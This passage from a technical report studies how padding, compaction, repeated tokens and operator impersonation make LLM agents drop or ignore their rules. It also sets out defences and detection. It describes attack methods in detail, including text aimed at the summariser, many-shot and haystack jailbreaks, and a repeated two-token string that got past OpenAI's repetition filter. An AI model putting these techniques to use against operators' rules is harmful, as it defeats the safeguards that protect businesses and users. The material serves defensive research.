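### Making compaction drop a rule on purpose

An attacker can influence a summary without access to the summariser. Chen assumes an outsider who can only supply text that the agent will read. In one attack, the outsider adds a lot of harmless-looking text to crowd out the rule. In the other, they include text meant to make the summariser leave the rule out.

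Neither attack raised the overall violation rate, which was 26 percent with bulk text, 28 percent with text aimed at the summariser and 30 percent after ordinary compaction. For bulk text, this is partly because the benchmark compacts every conversation regardless of length, so extra text can only crowd the rule out of the summary. In a deployed agent, extra text can also trigger a compaction that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The relevant comparison there is between 26 percent and the zero violations Chen found with the full conversation in view. The benchmark doesn't measure how much text an attacker would need to trigger compaction in any particular product.

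Text aimed at the summariser caused more violations of company policies once Chen tried several versions. With the most successful version for each model, the violation rate reached 100 percent for DeepSeek, 85 for GLM and 65 for Claude. A long hostile document without such text had already produced rates of 85, 40 and 40 percent, so the added text accounts for only part of the total. Picking the best of several versions also inflates these rates. But Claude had resisted the first version completely, so passing a test against one fixed attack is little evidence that a model will resist the next.

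### Pinning a rule through compaction

Pinning can protect a rule from compaction as well as from truncation. Chen's version puts the rule back after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens each time. It cut violations to zero for all seven models, both after ordinary compaction and under the two attacks in the main test.

Pinning the rule didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests, such as a purchase below the limit. They completed 99 percent of 84 permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90 percent when it was in the ordinary conversation. Labelling outside text as untrusted data, a common defence against prompt injection, didn't help because a label can't restore a rule that is no longer in the text. Violations stayed above 40 percent with this defence.

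Pinning sometimes failed against text that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules. When this text was in the recent part of the conversation, which compaction leaves unchanged, agents broke the rule in 17 percent of 60 sessions. Marking the pinned rule as something the conversation couldn't override reduced this to 10 percent, but the difference is only about four sessions and could easily be chance. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell a real operator from a fake one when both appear as text in the same window. Genuine rule changes would have to reach the software another way. A limit built into the payment system would still hold regardless of what the text claimed.

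Someone also has to decide what to pin. The shop can list its refund limit in advance, but Yue gave the instruction in the middle of a chat. OpenClaw and Inspect can remind an agent to save notes before compaction, but the agent still has to identify the rule as worth saving. Wang and colleagues use a separate small model that reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a list. The software then adds the list after the summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, agents followed the instruction 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent with the summary alone, which is little better than guessing.

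The small model reads only user messages, so a web page can't add a false rule to the list, but a rule in a policy document won't get onto it either. At the shop, the customer's messages are user messages too. Unless the software is set up to accept refund limits only from the supervisor, the list could preserve a rule the customer invented as reliably as the real one.

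## Do rules lose their force while they are still in the window?

A model can stop following a rule even when the whole rule is still in the input. How often this happens varies greatly with the model, the rule and the added text. Checking the input for missing rules won't reveal this dilution, so an operator has to compare how often the model follows the same rule in short and long inputs.

### Attention as a weighted average

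Language models combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a score for relevance. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information attached to those tokens. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, gives the standard formula:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / (exp(q · k₁) + exp(q · k₂) + … + exp(q · kₜ))

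Here q is a list of numbers computed from the current token, kᵢ is a similar list for token i, and their dot product q · kᵢ is the score. The denominator sums over all t tokens so far, so each additional token increases it and reduces the weight on the others, even if the new token has nothing to do with the question.

Suppose the shop's rules take up 200 tokens, and each of those tokens gets 20 times the weight of a filler token. With 2,000 filler tokens in the window, the rules get 4,000 of the 6,000 units of weight, or 67 percent. With 100,000 filler tokens, which is about 250 pages, they get 4,000 of 104,000, or about 4 percent.

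### Why real models can do better

The toy calculation assumes that a rule token always gets 20 times the weight of a filler token. A model could keep the rules at 67 percent beside 100,000 filler tokens by raising that ratio to 1,000. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, this only requires increasing the rule token's lead in score from about 3 to about 7. Liao cites a proof that a token's weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows unless its lead in score grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length. Training on long inputs can teach a model to give important tokens such a lead.

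A real model also computes many of these averages. It has dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that calculate their own weights, and a few heads that keep giving the instructions a large weight may be enough to keep them in force. Some layers don't average over the whole text. In one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, five of every six layers attend only to nearby tokens, according to *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026). Instructions with a small weight can also still determine the reply if the rest of the text is irrelevant to it. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether rules fade as the arithmetic suggests they might.

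### Prohibitions that fade over a conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, a model helps a user investigate a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model reads a policy file containing three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checks which of the eight rules the report follows.

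Some trials also added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools that the model didn't need. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3, the paper's main example, followed three of the rules. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| Turn | Include the incident number | No bullet points | No bullet points, with 20 added tools | No code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 50% | 100% |
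| 10 | 100% | 53% | 53% | 93% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 73% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 43% | 77% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% | 33% | 80% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 53% |

In Gamage's main result, which involved no added tools, Mistral's compliance with one rule fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, though the model always included the incident number. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but Mistral followed the other three prohibitions at least 87 percent of the time throughout. Adding tools lowered compliance at turn 5 but made no consistent difference from turn 10 onwards. The amount of text in the window does not, by itself, easily explain this pattern.

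Results for other models were mixed. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent without added tools, but it also broke one of the requirements in more than half the trials at every point. Nemotron 120B was erratic on both kinds of rule. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so fading isn't inevitable, at least in conversations of up to about 35,000 tokens. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a reply broke any rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial, even at turn 5, so this measure couldn't show a decline.

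Gamage attributes the difference between requirements and prohibitions to attention. In this explanation, the policy file gets less weight as the conversation grows, and the model falls back on habits such as using bullet points. Gamage couldn't check this because the companies' interfaces don't reveal attention weights. Another possibility is that the model imitates its earlier replies, which become part of the text it reads. A reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't visibly show the rule against them. Once a reply contains bullet points, the model can copy those too.

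Gamage argues that imitation can't be the main cause, because some models followed the requirements unreliably from the start. That objection seems weak, since a model that leaves out a required phrase in its early replies can then imitate those omissions. A better test, which Gamage suggests for future work, would be to replace the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule. If the prohibitions still faded, imitation of past mistakes couldn't be the reason.

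All eight rules were about formatting or wording. Gamage chose them because a program can check them reliably and because safety training doesn't cover them. The refund limit is also a prohibition that training doesn't cover, but a model may treat a rule about money differently from one about bullet points. Nobody has run this test with such a rule. The model also read the rules from a file, although the paper describes them as system-prompt instructions. Models trained to give system prompts priority might follow the rules better if they were placed there.

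If the pattern does carry over, it could mislead an operator. Suppose the shop requires a ticket number in every reply and monitors only that. The ticket numbers could keep appearing long after the assistant had stopped following the refund limit.

### A book between the rules and the request

Lowet and Kurzeja tested a system prompt about safety on Qwen3.5-4B, a small downloadable model. They used a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Between the system prompt and the jailbreak, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens (about 160 pages) from a 1908 book on the history of the horse.

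Without a system prompt or padding, about 45 percent of the attacks failed. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised this to about 65 percent, and a long summary of Anthropic's principles for its Claude models raised it to about 87 percent. With the book between the system prompt and the attack, the benefit shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with a system prompt than without one.

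The padding also affected the model when it had no system prompt, but not in a steady direction:

| Padding, in tokens | Attacks that failed without a system prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 8,192 | 53% |
| 16,384 | 51% |
| 32,768 | 46% |
| 65,536 | 36% |

Comparing results with and without the prompt at the same length separates the prompt's weakening from the effect of padding on the model's trained behavior. Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the prompt worked mainly because it was close to the attack. The results partly fit this explanation, since dilution could reduce the prompt's benefit to zero, but it doesn't explain how the prompt became a disadvantage.

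They also tried defences that change the model's internal calculations at every token instead of adding text to the window, and these remained effective at every length. One of these, which they call a constitutional adapter, is a small add-on to the model's weights. But it made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a shop that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't install one.

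This is the clearest evidence that harmless text can weaken a safety instruction that is still in the window, but it comes from one small model and one family of jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja left out the other attacks because padding alone changed the attacks' success rates so much that the prompt's effect was hard to isolate. Qwen3.5-4B also uses a different form of attention from the toy calculation in three of every four layers, so distant instructions may weaken at a different rate in other models, or not at all.

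### Can long text weaken training too?

Other experiments tested refusals that models had learned in training, with no operator's rule in the window. They show how long inputs affect a model's caution in general, but not whether a rule such as a refund limit loses force.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, combined 80 harmful requests with long, harmless text. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did what the request asked, so a confused answer didn't count. The table's last column covers many-shot jailbreaking, a different attack that also uses long inputs.

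| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The attack's success rate more than doubled against Llama and nearly doubled against Qwen. Against Gemini, it rose by about five requests out of 80, which could be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also got worse at carrying out the requests, so the attack didn't succeed more often.

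The position of the request made a large difference. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, attacks succeeded more often when the request was at the beginning than at the end. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also produced the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it overlooked the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly uses requests followed immediately by a refusal, so a request separated from the reply by many pages is unfamiliar to the model. They recommend that operators put the user's request at the end.

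Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that extra text can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. They gave four models harmful tasks that required tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 40 percent according to the results section, or to about 10 percent according to the abstract. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

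Fewer refusals didn't mean more harm, because the models were also becoming less able to do the tasks. Grok 4 Fast deteriorated sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it completed none of the harmless tasks used for comparison. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused all of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. A model that is failing at tasks may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to safety, so the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

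In a smaller test by Liao, flooding had no effect. Liao added more than 3,200 tokens of text, including claims that the rules no longer applied, to three adversarial prompts. The model refused two of them and answered the third with safety guidance. The results were the same with and without a mechanism that protects the system prompt from losing attention. Liao concludes that the safety training in the model's weights was enough to resist the flooding without that mechanism.

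That conclusion is plausible for requests about explosives or biological weapons, and it matches Chen's finding that losing a written rule mattered far more for company policies than for safety norms. But the test used only three prompts and a short flood, which filled less than 3 percent of the base model's 128,000-token window. In the toy calculation, the rules would still have 56 percent of the weight beside 3,200 filler tokens. The test is therefore weak evidence of what 100,000 tokens would do, or of how a flood affects rules that exist only in the text.

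Most of the models in these experiments are small or no longer current, and how well instructions persist differs widely between models. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, measures how often a model that has refused a harmful request later gives in under continued pressure. The rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and no more than 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for Mistral Large 3. These figures don't measure dilution, because the benchmark applies pressure rather than adding harmless text, but they suggest that one model's result is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company.

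### Does it matter what the filler is about?

The toy calculation gives every filler token the same weight, but a real model should give more weight to text that seems relevant. With 2,000 filler tokens, raising the weight of each from 1 to 5 would reduce the rules' share from 67 percent to 29 percent. An attacker would therefore need less filler if it seemed relevant.

Shah and colleagues found that, with Llama, text on the same subject as the harmful request raised the attack's success rate much more than unrelated text did. They suggest that the model spreads its attention over relevant text, leaving less for the harmful request, but gives little attention to irrelevant text. However, their unrelated text was HTML code, so the two kinds of filler differed in form as well as subject.

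Hadeliya and colleagues separated these differences better by testing encyclopedia articles on the subject of the task, fiction on other subjects, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks with the fiction, followed by the articles, the random tokens and the task descriptions. Relevant text therefore didn't help the attacker more than ordinary unrelated prose. However, this score also depends on whether the model can finish a task with several steps, which Shah and colleagues' requests didn't require.

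Gamage tested whether the content of the filler matters, using two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the 20 cloud tools raised the share of trials with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. Gamage replaced them with descriptions of simple monitoring tools, which were similar in structure but unrelated to managing cloud systems. These produced only 38 percent of the increase for Gemini and none of it for Llama, although they were somewhat longer. Gamage therefore attributes 62 to 100 percent of the effect to content rather than length.

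In this control, Gamage didn't record results for individual rules with these two models, so it isn't clear whether prohibitions caused the increase. The control also didn't include Mistral or Qwen, where the bullet-point rule faded most clearly. Still, all three studies found that inputs of similar length could have quite different effects. An operator who only counts tokens will miss part of the risk, and a test with random filler may not show what 400 pages of real order records would do.

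### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, depends much more directly on content. The attacker fills the window with sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a new request, and the model continues the pattern. The attack needs a long window only to fit many examples, which don't have to push a rule out of the window or bury it.

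Replacing the examples with harmless text of the same length would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length. If the attack stopped working, the examples were responsible, and if it still worked, length played a part. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the two effects are separate. Long harmless text succeeded more often than many-shot jailbreaking on three of the four models, but on Gemini many-shot jailbreaking succeeded far more often. On Mistral, adding the examples made attacks less successful than the plain request.

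The two effects can still overlap in an ordinary conversation. If the shop's assistant has already approved several refunds above $100, those approvals serve as examples for the next request. The same process may explain part of Gamage's results, although in that study the model produced the examples itself, without an attacker.

### Is there a danger point at 60 or 70 percent?

Cohen writes that context stuffing becomes effective once a page fills more than 60 to 70 percent of the agent's window, and that its success rises sharply as the page displaces the system prompt. For Astra, the page would need at least 630,000 tokens, or nearly 1,600 pages of text. An operator might be tempted to set an alarm at that level.

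Cohen states the claim in a single sentence, without data or the name of a model. The test agent was an in-house simulation, and the paper labels several of its other results as illustrative or projected. The explanation is also incomplete. A page that fills 70 percent of the window displaces other text only if the rest of the input and the space reserved for the reply take up more than the remaining 30 percent, or if the application sets a lower limit of its own.

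If dilution were the cause instead, we would have no reason to expect the same percentage for every model. An alarm set at 60 percent of the window would have missed two observed failures. Gamage saw the bullet-point rule fade in conversations of at most 35,000 tokens, in models with windows of 128,000 tokens or more. Grok 4 Fast lost most of its ability to do tasks by 100,000 tokens, which is 5 percent of its advertised window of two million.

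### Repeating the rules

The obvious remedy for dilution is to repeat the rules during the conversation. In the toy calculation, ten copies of the 200-token rules beside 100,000 filler tokens would have 29 percent of the weight, compared with 4 percent for one copy, and would add 1,800 tokens. If a model gives more weight to nearby text, a single copy just before the latest request might work as well.

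Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage says in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it. The intervals are also too long for a rule that matters, because they come from the point at which the model follows the bullet-point rule only half the time. If a shop repeated its refund limit at these intervals, half of its replies could be breaking the limit by the time the reminder came. The interval for Qwen also matches the trials without added tools. With the tools, Qwen followed the rule in only 10 percent of trials at turn 5.

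Other evidence that repeating rules helps is indirect. Chen's pinning and Wang and colleagues' reminders worked after compaction, but most of their benefit came from restoring rules that a summary had deleted. Lowet and Kurzeja's safety prompts worked well right next to the attack and badly at a distance, which suggests that a fresh copy near the request would help, though they didn't test this.

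Gamage's alternative is to end or reset a session before the rule becomes unreliable, at about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. This would rule out many tasks that people use long windows for. For example, 400 pages of order records come to about 160,000 tokens. The shop could instead put the rules and the customer's request after the records, close to the reply.

Because the results vary so much between models, the shop would have to test its own assistant. It could ask for a $400 refund after 10, 100 and 400 pages of real order records, with and without a second copy of the limit just before the request. It could repeat each version often enough to notice a rule that fails one time in twenty. If the assistant never fails in 60 attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 5 percent.

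## What does repeated text do to a model?

Repeated text can make a model stop following instructions that are still in its context window, sometimes after only a few hundred tokens. The clearest experiments date from 2023 and used models that OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models still produce strange output when they read or copy long repetitions, but there appears to be no published test of whether they also stop following an earlier rule.

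### Two questions and 350 carriage returns

In 2023 the file-storage company Dropbox was considering products built on OpenAI's models, and its security team was checking what users could do to them through typed text. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple test of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The team sent it two questions in one message, the first about the name of the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the second about the meaning of life. Between the questions they put carriage returns, invisible characters that move a cursor back to the start of a line. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when there was one carriage return between them, but only the second when there were 350.

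The 350 carriage returns took up less than 9 percent of GPT-3.5's 4,096-token window, so the first question hadn't been cut to make the prompt fit. Length alone doesn't explain the result either, because the model still answered both questions when the prompt contained 4,000 backspace characters, about as many as would fit. But when each backspace was written as a backslash followed by the letter b, 450 of them were enough to make the model skip the first question.

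Carriage returns and backspaces both let new text print over old text, so the team initially wondered whether the model was treating the first question as overwritten. It wasn't, but the idea shaped the next experiment.

### Instructions that stopped working

The second experiment is closer to the shop's situation, because the operator's instructions came first and the user's text followed. The instructions told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied text, to give a fixed "I don't know" reply to anything the text didn't cover, and to follow no new instructions. The supplied text was a one-line test message. Breitenbach and colleagues then asked six questions, each with up to 3,831 written-out backspaces in front of it.

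| What the user asks for | Backspaces by which the instructions had failed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a 1982 science-fiction film | 587 | Named the right film, which the supplied text didn't mention |
| What "this" is | 1,355 | Ignored the supplied text |
| The first 100 words of the prompt | 1,355 | Ignored its instructions |
| A description of the supplied text | 2,379 | Lost track of the text |
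| The meaning of life | 2,379 | Answered instead of giving the "I don't know" reply |
| All of the prompt's instructions | 3,831 | Answered an unrelated mathematics question |

Even the longest of these prompts fit in the context window, with a couple of hundred tokens left for the reply. The model therefore received the instructions every time, and truncation can't explain why it stopped following them.

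The film question is the most worrying result for an operator. After 587 backspaces, the model no longer followed the rule but still answered the question correctly. A customer who wants a $400 refund needs this combination. With 3,831 backspaces, the model no longer understood the question either. When asked for the first 100 words of the prompt, it recited digits of pi. A model in that state is useless to the shop but also unlikely to approve a refund, so an attacker can easily use too much repetition.

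The thresholds are rough because the team tried only seven amounts of filler and sent each prompt once. The rule they tested was about which source to use, and a model might keep following a rule about money or safety through more filler.

GPT-4 was harder to disrupt. Breitenbach and colleagues first described the version with a window of about 8,000 tokens as resistant, and saw similar failures in the 32,000-token version only with more than 10,000 backspaces. A broader test in August 2023 showed that the smaller version was vulnerable too. Dropbox's *llm-security* (2023), a public collection of the team's code and results, reports how many copies of each of 926 short strings it took to make a model skip the first of two questions. The most effective strings took 124 copies with GPT-3.5. One string that worked on both models took 272 copies with GPT-3.5 and 1,984 with the smaller version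 of GPT-4, which is about seven times as many and filled about a quarter of its window.

### Repeated tokens, not special characters

Many of the 926 strings were ordinary letters or punctuation marks with a space in front, and dozens of them worked at least as well as carriage returns, so it was unlikely that the model was reacting to special characters. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), the team concluded in October 2023 that the cause was the repetition of tokens. They put 16,000 copies of an everyday English word between the same two questions. A version of GPT-3.5 with a larger context window skipped the first question, then repeated one sentence about being a good person until it ran out of space.

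The same effect, rather than truncation, might explain the list of names in AWS's demonstration with a short string repeated 10,000 times.

Readers can't easily tell from a text how many tokens repeat in it. Breitenbach and Wood mention an English word that is one token with a space in front of it and three tokens without. Tokenizers may also merge repeated letters into longer tokens. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer OpenAI uses for some of its models turns a row of 300 b's into 75 copies of a four-letter token. A row of 302 becomes the same 75 tokens and one shorter token at the end.

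In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It typically repeated the word several hundred times and then diverged, meaning that it began writing something else. Most of this new text was nonsense, but a small part was copied word for word from its training data. The group collected more than 10,000 such passages for $200 in fees. Repeating the word many times in the prompt itself could also cause divergence, often with fewer than 200 copies.

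Nasr and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model revert from chatbot behavior to its original task of continuing text from the internet. If this is right, it matters for in-context rules as well as for privacy, because a model learns to follow a system prompt during its chatbot training. Breitenbach and Wood think the same effect caused the odd answers in their own experiments. That seems plausible for the digits of pi, but less so for the film question, where the model still behaved like a helpful chatbot except that it no longer followed the restriction.

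### OpenAI's filters

By the time Nasr and colleagues published their paper on training data in November 2023, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token too many times. This restriction matched the paper's finding that repeating words of more than one token "never" made ChatGPT diverge. ChatGPT either kept repeating those words correctly or replied that doing so wouldn't be productive.

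Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox showed that repeating a string of more than one token could work after all. On January 8, 2024, they sent GPT-3.5 a two-token string repeated 2,048 times. The filter let it through, and the reply contained sentences from the manual of a programming tool. The next day they sent GPT-4 a different two-token phrase, repeated 12,000 times, and got part of the Book of Genesis, almost word for word from a modern translation. They reported the results to OpenAI on January 24. By January 29, the filter also blocked repeated strings of more than one token.

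The first filter counts identical neighbouring tokens, so it misses a repeated pair of different tokens. If we write the two tokens as A and B, the prompt reads A B A B A B, and no token is ever next to a copy of itself, even after 12,000 repetitions. To catch the pattern, a detector has to compare each token with the one two places earlier, or five places earlier if the repeated unit has five tokens. It therefore has to look for repeated units of many lengths, which a linear-time scan can do with little computation.

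Both of Dropbox's examples were two tokens long, so there is less evidence about longer units, such as the five-token phrase in the shop example. But a filter that checked only for units of up to two tokens would repeat OpenAI's mistake of assuming that the known attacks are the only ones. Dropbox also warns that looking for specific sequences may miss many attacks, and suggests analysing how often characters occur in the input.

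Operators also can't assume that a filter from 2024 protects newer models. In July 2025 Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested how well models copy repeated words. It left out GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter blocked the reply in 60 percent of tasks. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, refused 2.6 percent of tasks, which suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the same filter to it. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has no such filter unless it adds one.

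### Why a repeated token can resemble the first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation, which involves attention sinks. These are tokens that receive a very large share of a model's attention although they carry little information. The sink is usually the first token of the input. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of the attention heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

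A sink is useful because attention weights add up to 1. When nothing in the text is relevant to an attention head's function, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it. Models can depend heavily on sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how models with a sliding window, which drops old tokens as new ones arrive, break down when the first few tokens are dropped. Keeping four of those tokens restores normal performance.

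To use the first token in this way, a model has to identify it. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 does so in two steps. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The first layer's attention heads tend to attend to other tokens when there are any, so only the first token's output from that layer consists entirely of its own information, which marks it as first. In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this mark by adding very large numbers to the token's internal representation, and these attract attention in later layers.

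A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same mark. The first layer's output for the latest copy is a weighted average:

output = s × (information from the earlier text) + (1 − s) × (information from the repeated token)

Here s is the share of attention that goes to the text before the run, such as the system prompt. All the copies carry the same information at this stage, so it doesn't matter how the head divides its attention among them. As the run grows, s shrinks towards zero, for the same reason that a rule loses weight in the toy calculation of dilution. If 200 tokens of earlier text get the same weight per token as the copies, s is 50 percent after 200 copies, 9 percent after 2,000 and 1 percent after 20,000. The output then contains almost only the repeated token's information, as if that token stood alone at the start of the input.

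The neurons respond to this false mark too, so a run of repeated tokens can give the model hundreds of sinks instead of one. Yona and colleagues argue that this disrupts normal processing and makes the model diverge. The extra sinks could also explain why a model ignores an earlier rule, since they take attention that might otherwise go to the rule, but Yona and colleagues didn't test this.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

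Yona and colleagues tested each step. They compared Llama 2's first-layer output for a single word with its output for the same word after a short introduction and up to 500 copies. The two outputs became more alike as the number of copies grew. When they then switched off the suspected neurons, the very large numbers shrank in both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce them in both places.

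The paper also describes a patch that holds one of these neurons at its normal level for every token except the first. In examples with Llama 1, the unpatched model drifted from repeating a word into a passage about nineteenth-century America, and the patch stopped this kind of drift. With the patch, the models' scores on five standard tests changed by less than two percentage points. The paper gives no figure for how often the patch works.

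Creating false sinks took 450 copies in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words never created them in Llama 2, however often the researchers repeated them. This fits the earlier results on OpenAI's models, where 4,000 backspace characters had no effect and repeating some words extracted over 100 times as much training data as repeating others.

Repeated strings of two tokens are harder to explain, because the average of A and B differs from either token alone. Yona and colleagues devised an attack that suggests a possible explanation. In Llama 2, several attention heads each mark a particular group of tokens, and different tokens from the same group can activate the neurons without any exact repetition. A two-token string might therefore work if both tokens belong to the same group and fail if they don't. That would explain why the ChatGPT paper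 reported no effect from multi-token words while Dropbox's team found some that worked. A detector of exact repetition would also miss some inputs that exploit this weakness, although Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often their attack succeeds.

The experiments used four small models from 2023 and 2024. They didn't include OpenAI's models, on which others had discovered the effect. Among the four, the way the first layer recognises the first token was specific to Llama 2. It remains unclear how the extra sinks lead a model to release training data.

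Two papers support parts of the explanation in other models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B reads only copies of one token, the internal measurements become nearly the same at every position, and every position behaves like a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that in all five models tested, the first token stopped being a special sink when every token was the same. Adding one different token largely restored the sink in two Llama models and partly in Qwen2-7B. A real prompt always contains some different text, so these tests show an extreme case.

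The explanation may not apply to some newer designs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes one in which an attention head can output nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. Outsiders can't tell which of the leading commercial models this would affect, because the companies behind them don't publish enough about their designs.

### Do newer models still fail?

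For its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tested models for divergence with 3,750 prompts that filled the context with repeated tokens, using 125 different characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for two Gemini 2.0 models. Only about 0.2 percent of the resulting text matched training data, and much of that was standard code or web text, so Google had largely contained the privacy problem.

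Older models did not always diverge either. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) sent 500 such prompts to Llama 2 70B, which diverged on 78 percent and kept repeating the word on the rest. They consider asking a model to repeat a word an unreliable way to make it diverge.

In other tests, models have to copy repeated text exactly. Chroma used up to 10,000 copies of a word or phrase, with one different word hidden among them, and every model became less accurate as the text grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro began adding unrelated words at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. In tests with much shorter texts, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied random letters almost perfectly but made far more mistakes with repeated ones. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 112 of 500 attempts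 with repeated letters, but never with random ones.

These copying failures probably have a different cause from the lost instructions. To copy varied text, a model can find the last few letters it wrote in the original and continue from there. In a row of identical letters, every place matches, so this method can't track how much has been copied. Guo and colleagues prove that in one simplified class of models, as a run grows, adding another copy eventually makes no difference to the next-token prediction. Such a model can't both copy a very long run correctly and stop at the right place. Because this is a failure of counting, a model that miscounts 300 b's may still follow an instruction such as a refund limit.

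Repetition can also change a model's predictions long before it causes any of these failures. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely a model was to use it in the next sentence. In 13 downloadable models, the first few copies generally made the noun more likely and further copies made it less likely. With Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability fell from 22 percent after three copies to 6.5 percent after 30. The test used single words, so the result may not apply to whole instructions, but it's a reason for operators to spread reminders of a rule through the conversation instead of pasting 30 copies in a row.

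None of these tests put a rule before the repeated text and a request to break that rule after it, as Dropbox's team did in 2023. Without such a test on a model from 2025 or 2026, we can't say whether repeated text would make a current assistant ignore its refund limit. An operator could run one fairly cheaply, but should vary both the length of the repeated unit and the number of copies. GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer after 587 backspaces and nonsense after 3,831, so a test with only the largest number of copies could miss the range that produces forbidden answers.

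Repetition can also waste computation when no rule is at stake. Breitenbach and Wood report that in January 2024, an eight-token request kept GPT-4 repeating a phrase until the connection timed out after ten minutes. In 2026, Qwen3.5 answered a request to copy 300 b's with 79,984 characters. Capping reply length limits this waste.

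## What signs give context stuffing away?

An operator can look for stuffing by measuring how long the incoming text is and how much of it repeats, and by checking that the finished prompt still contains the safety instructions. These checks require only counting and text comparison. Many operators already run guardrail models against prompt injection, but these detect stuffing poorly because they check for hostile commands and often process only a small part of the input.

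### Counting tokens by source

Before assembling a request, the software can separately count the tokens in the user's messages, each retrieved document and each tool result. Dividing the untrusted total by the effective budget gives the share of the available space that untrusted text takes up. Dividing the number of characters by four gives a rough token count for English and takes almost no computation. The final figure should come from the model's own tokenizer, which still takes far less computation than running the model.

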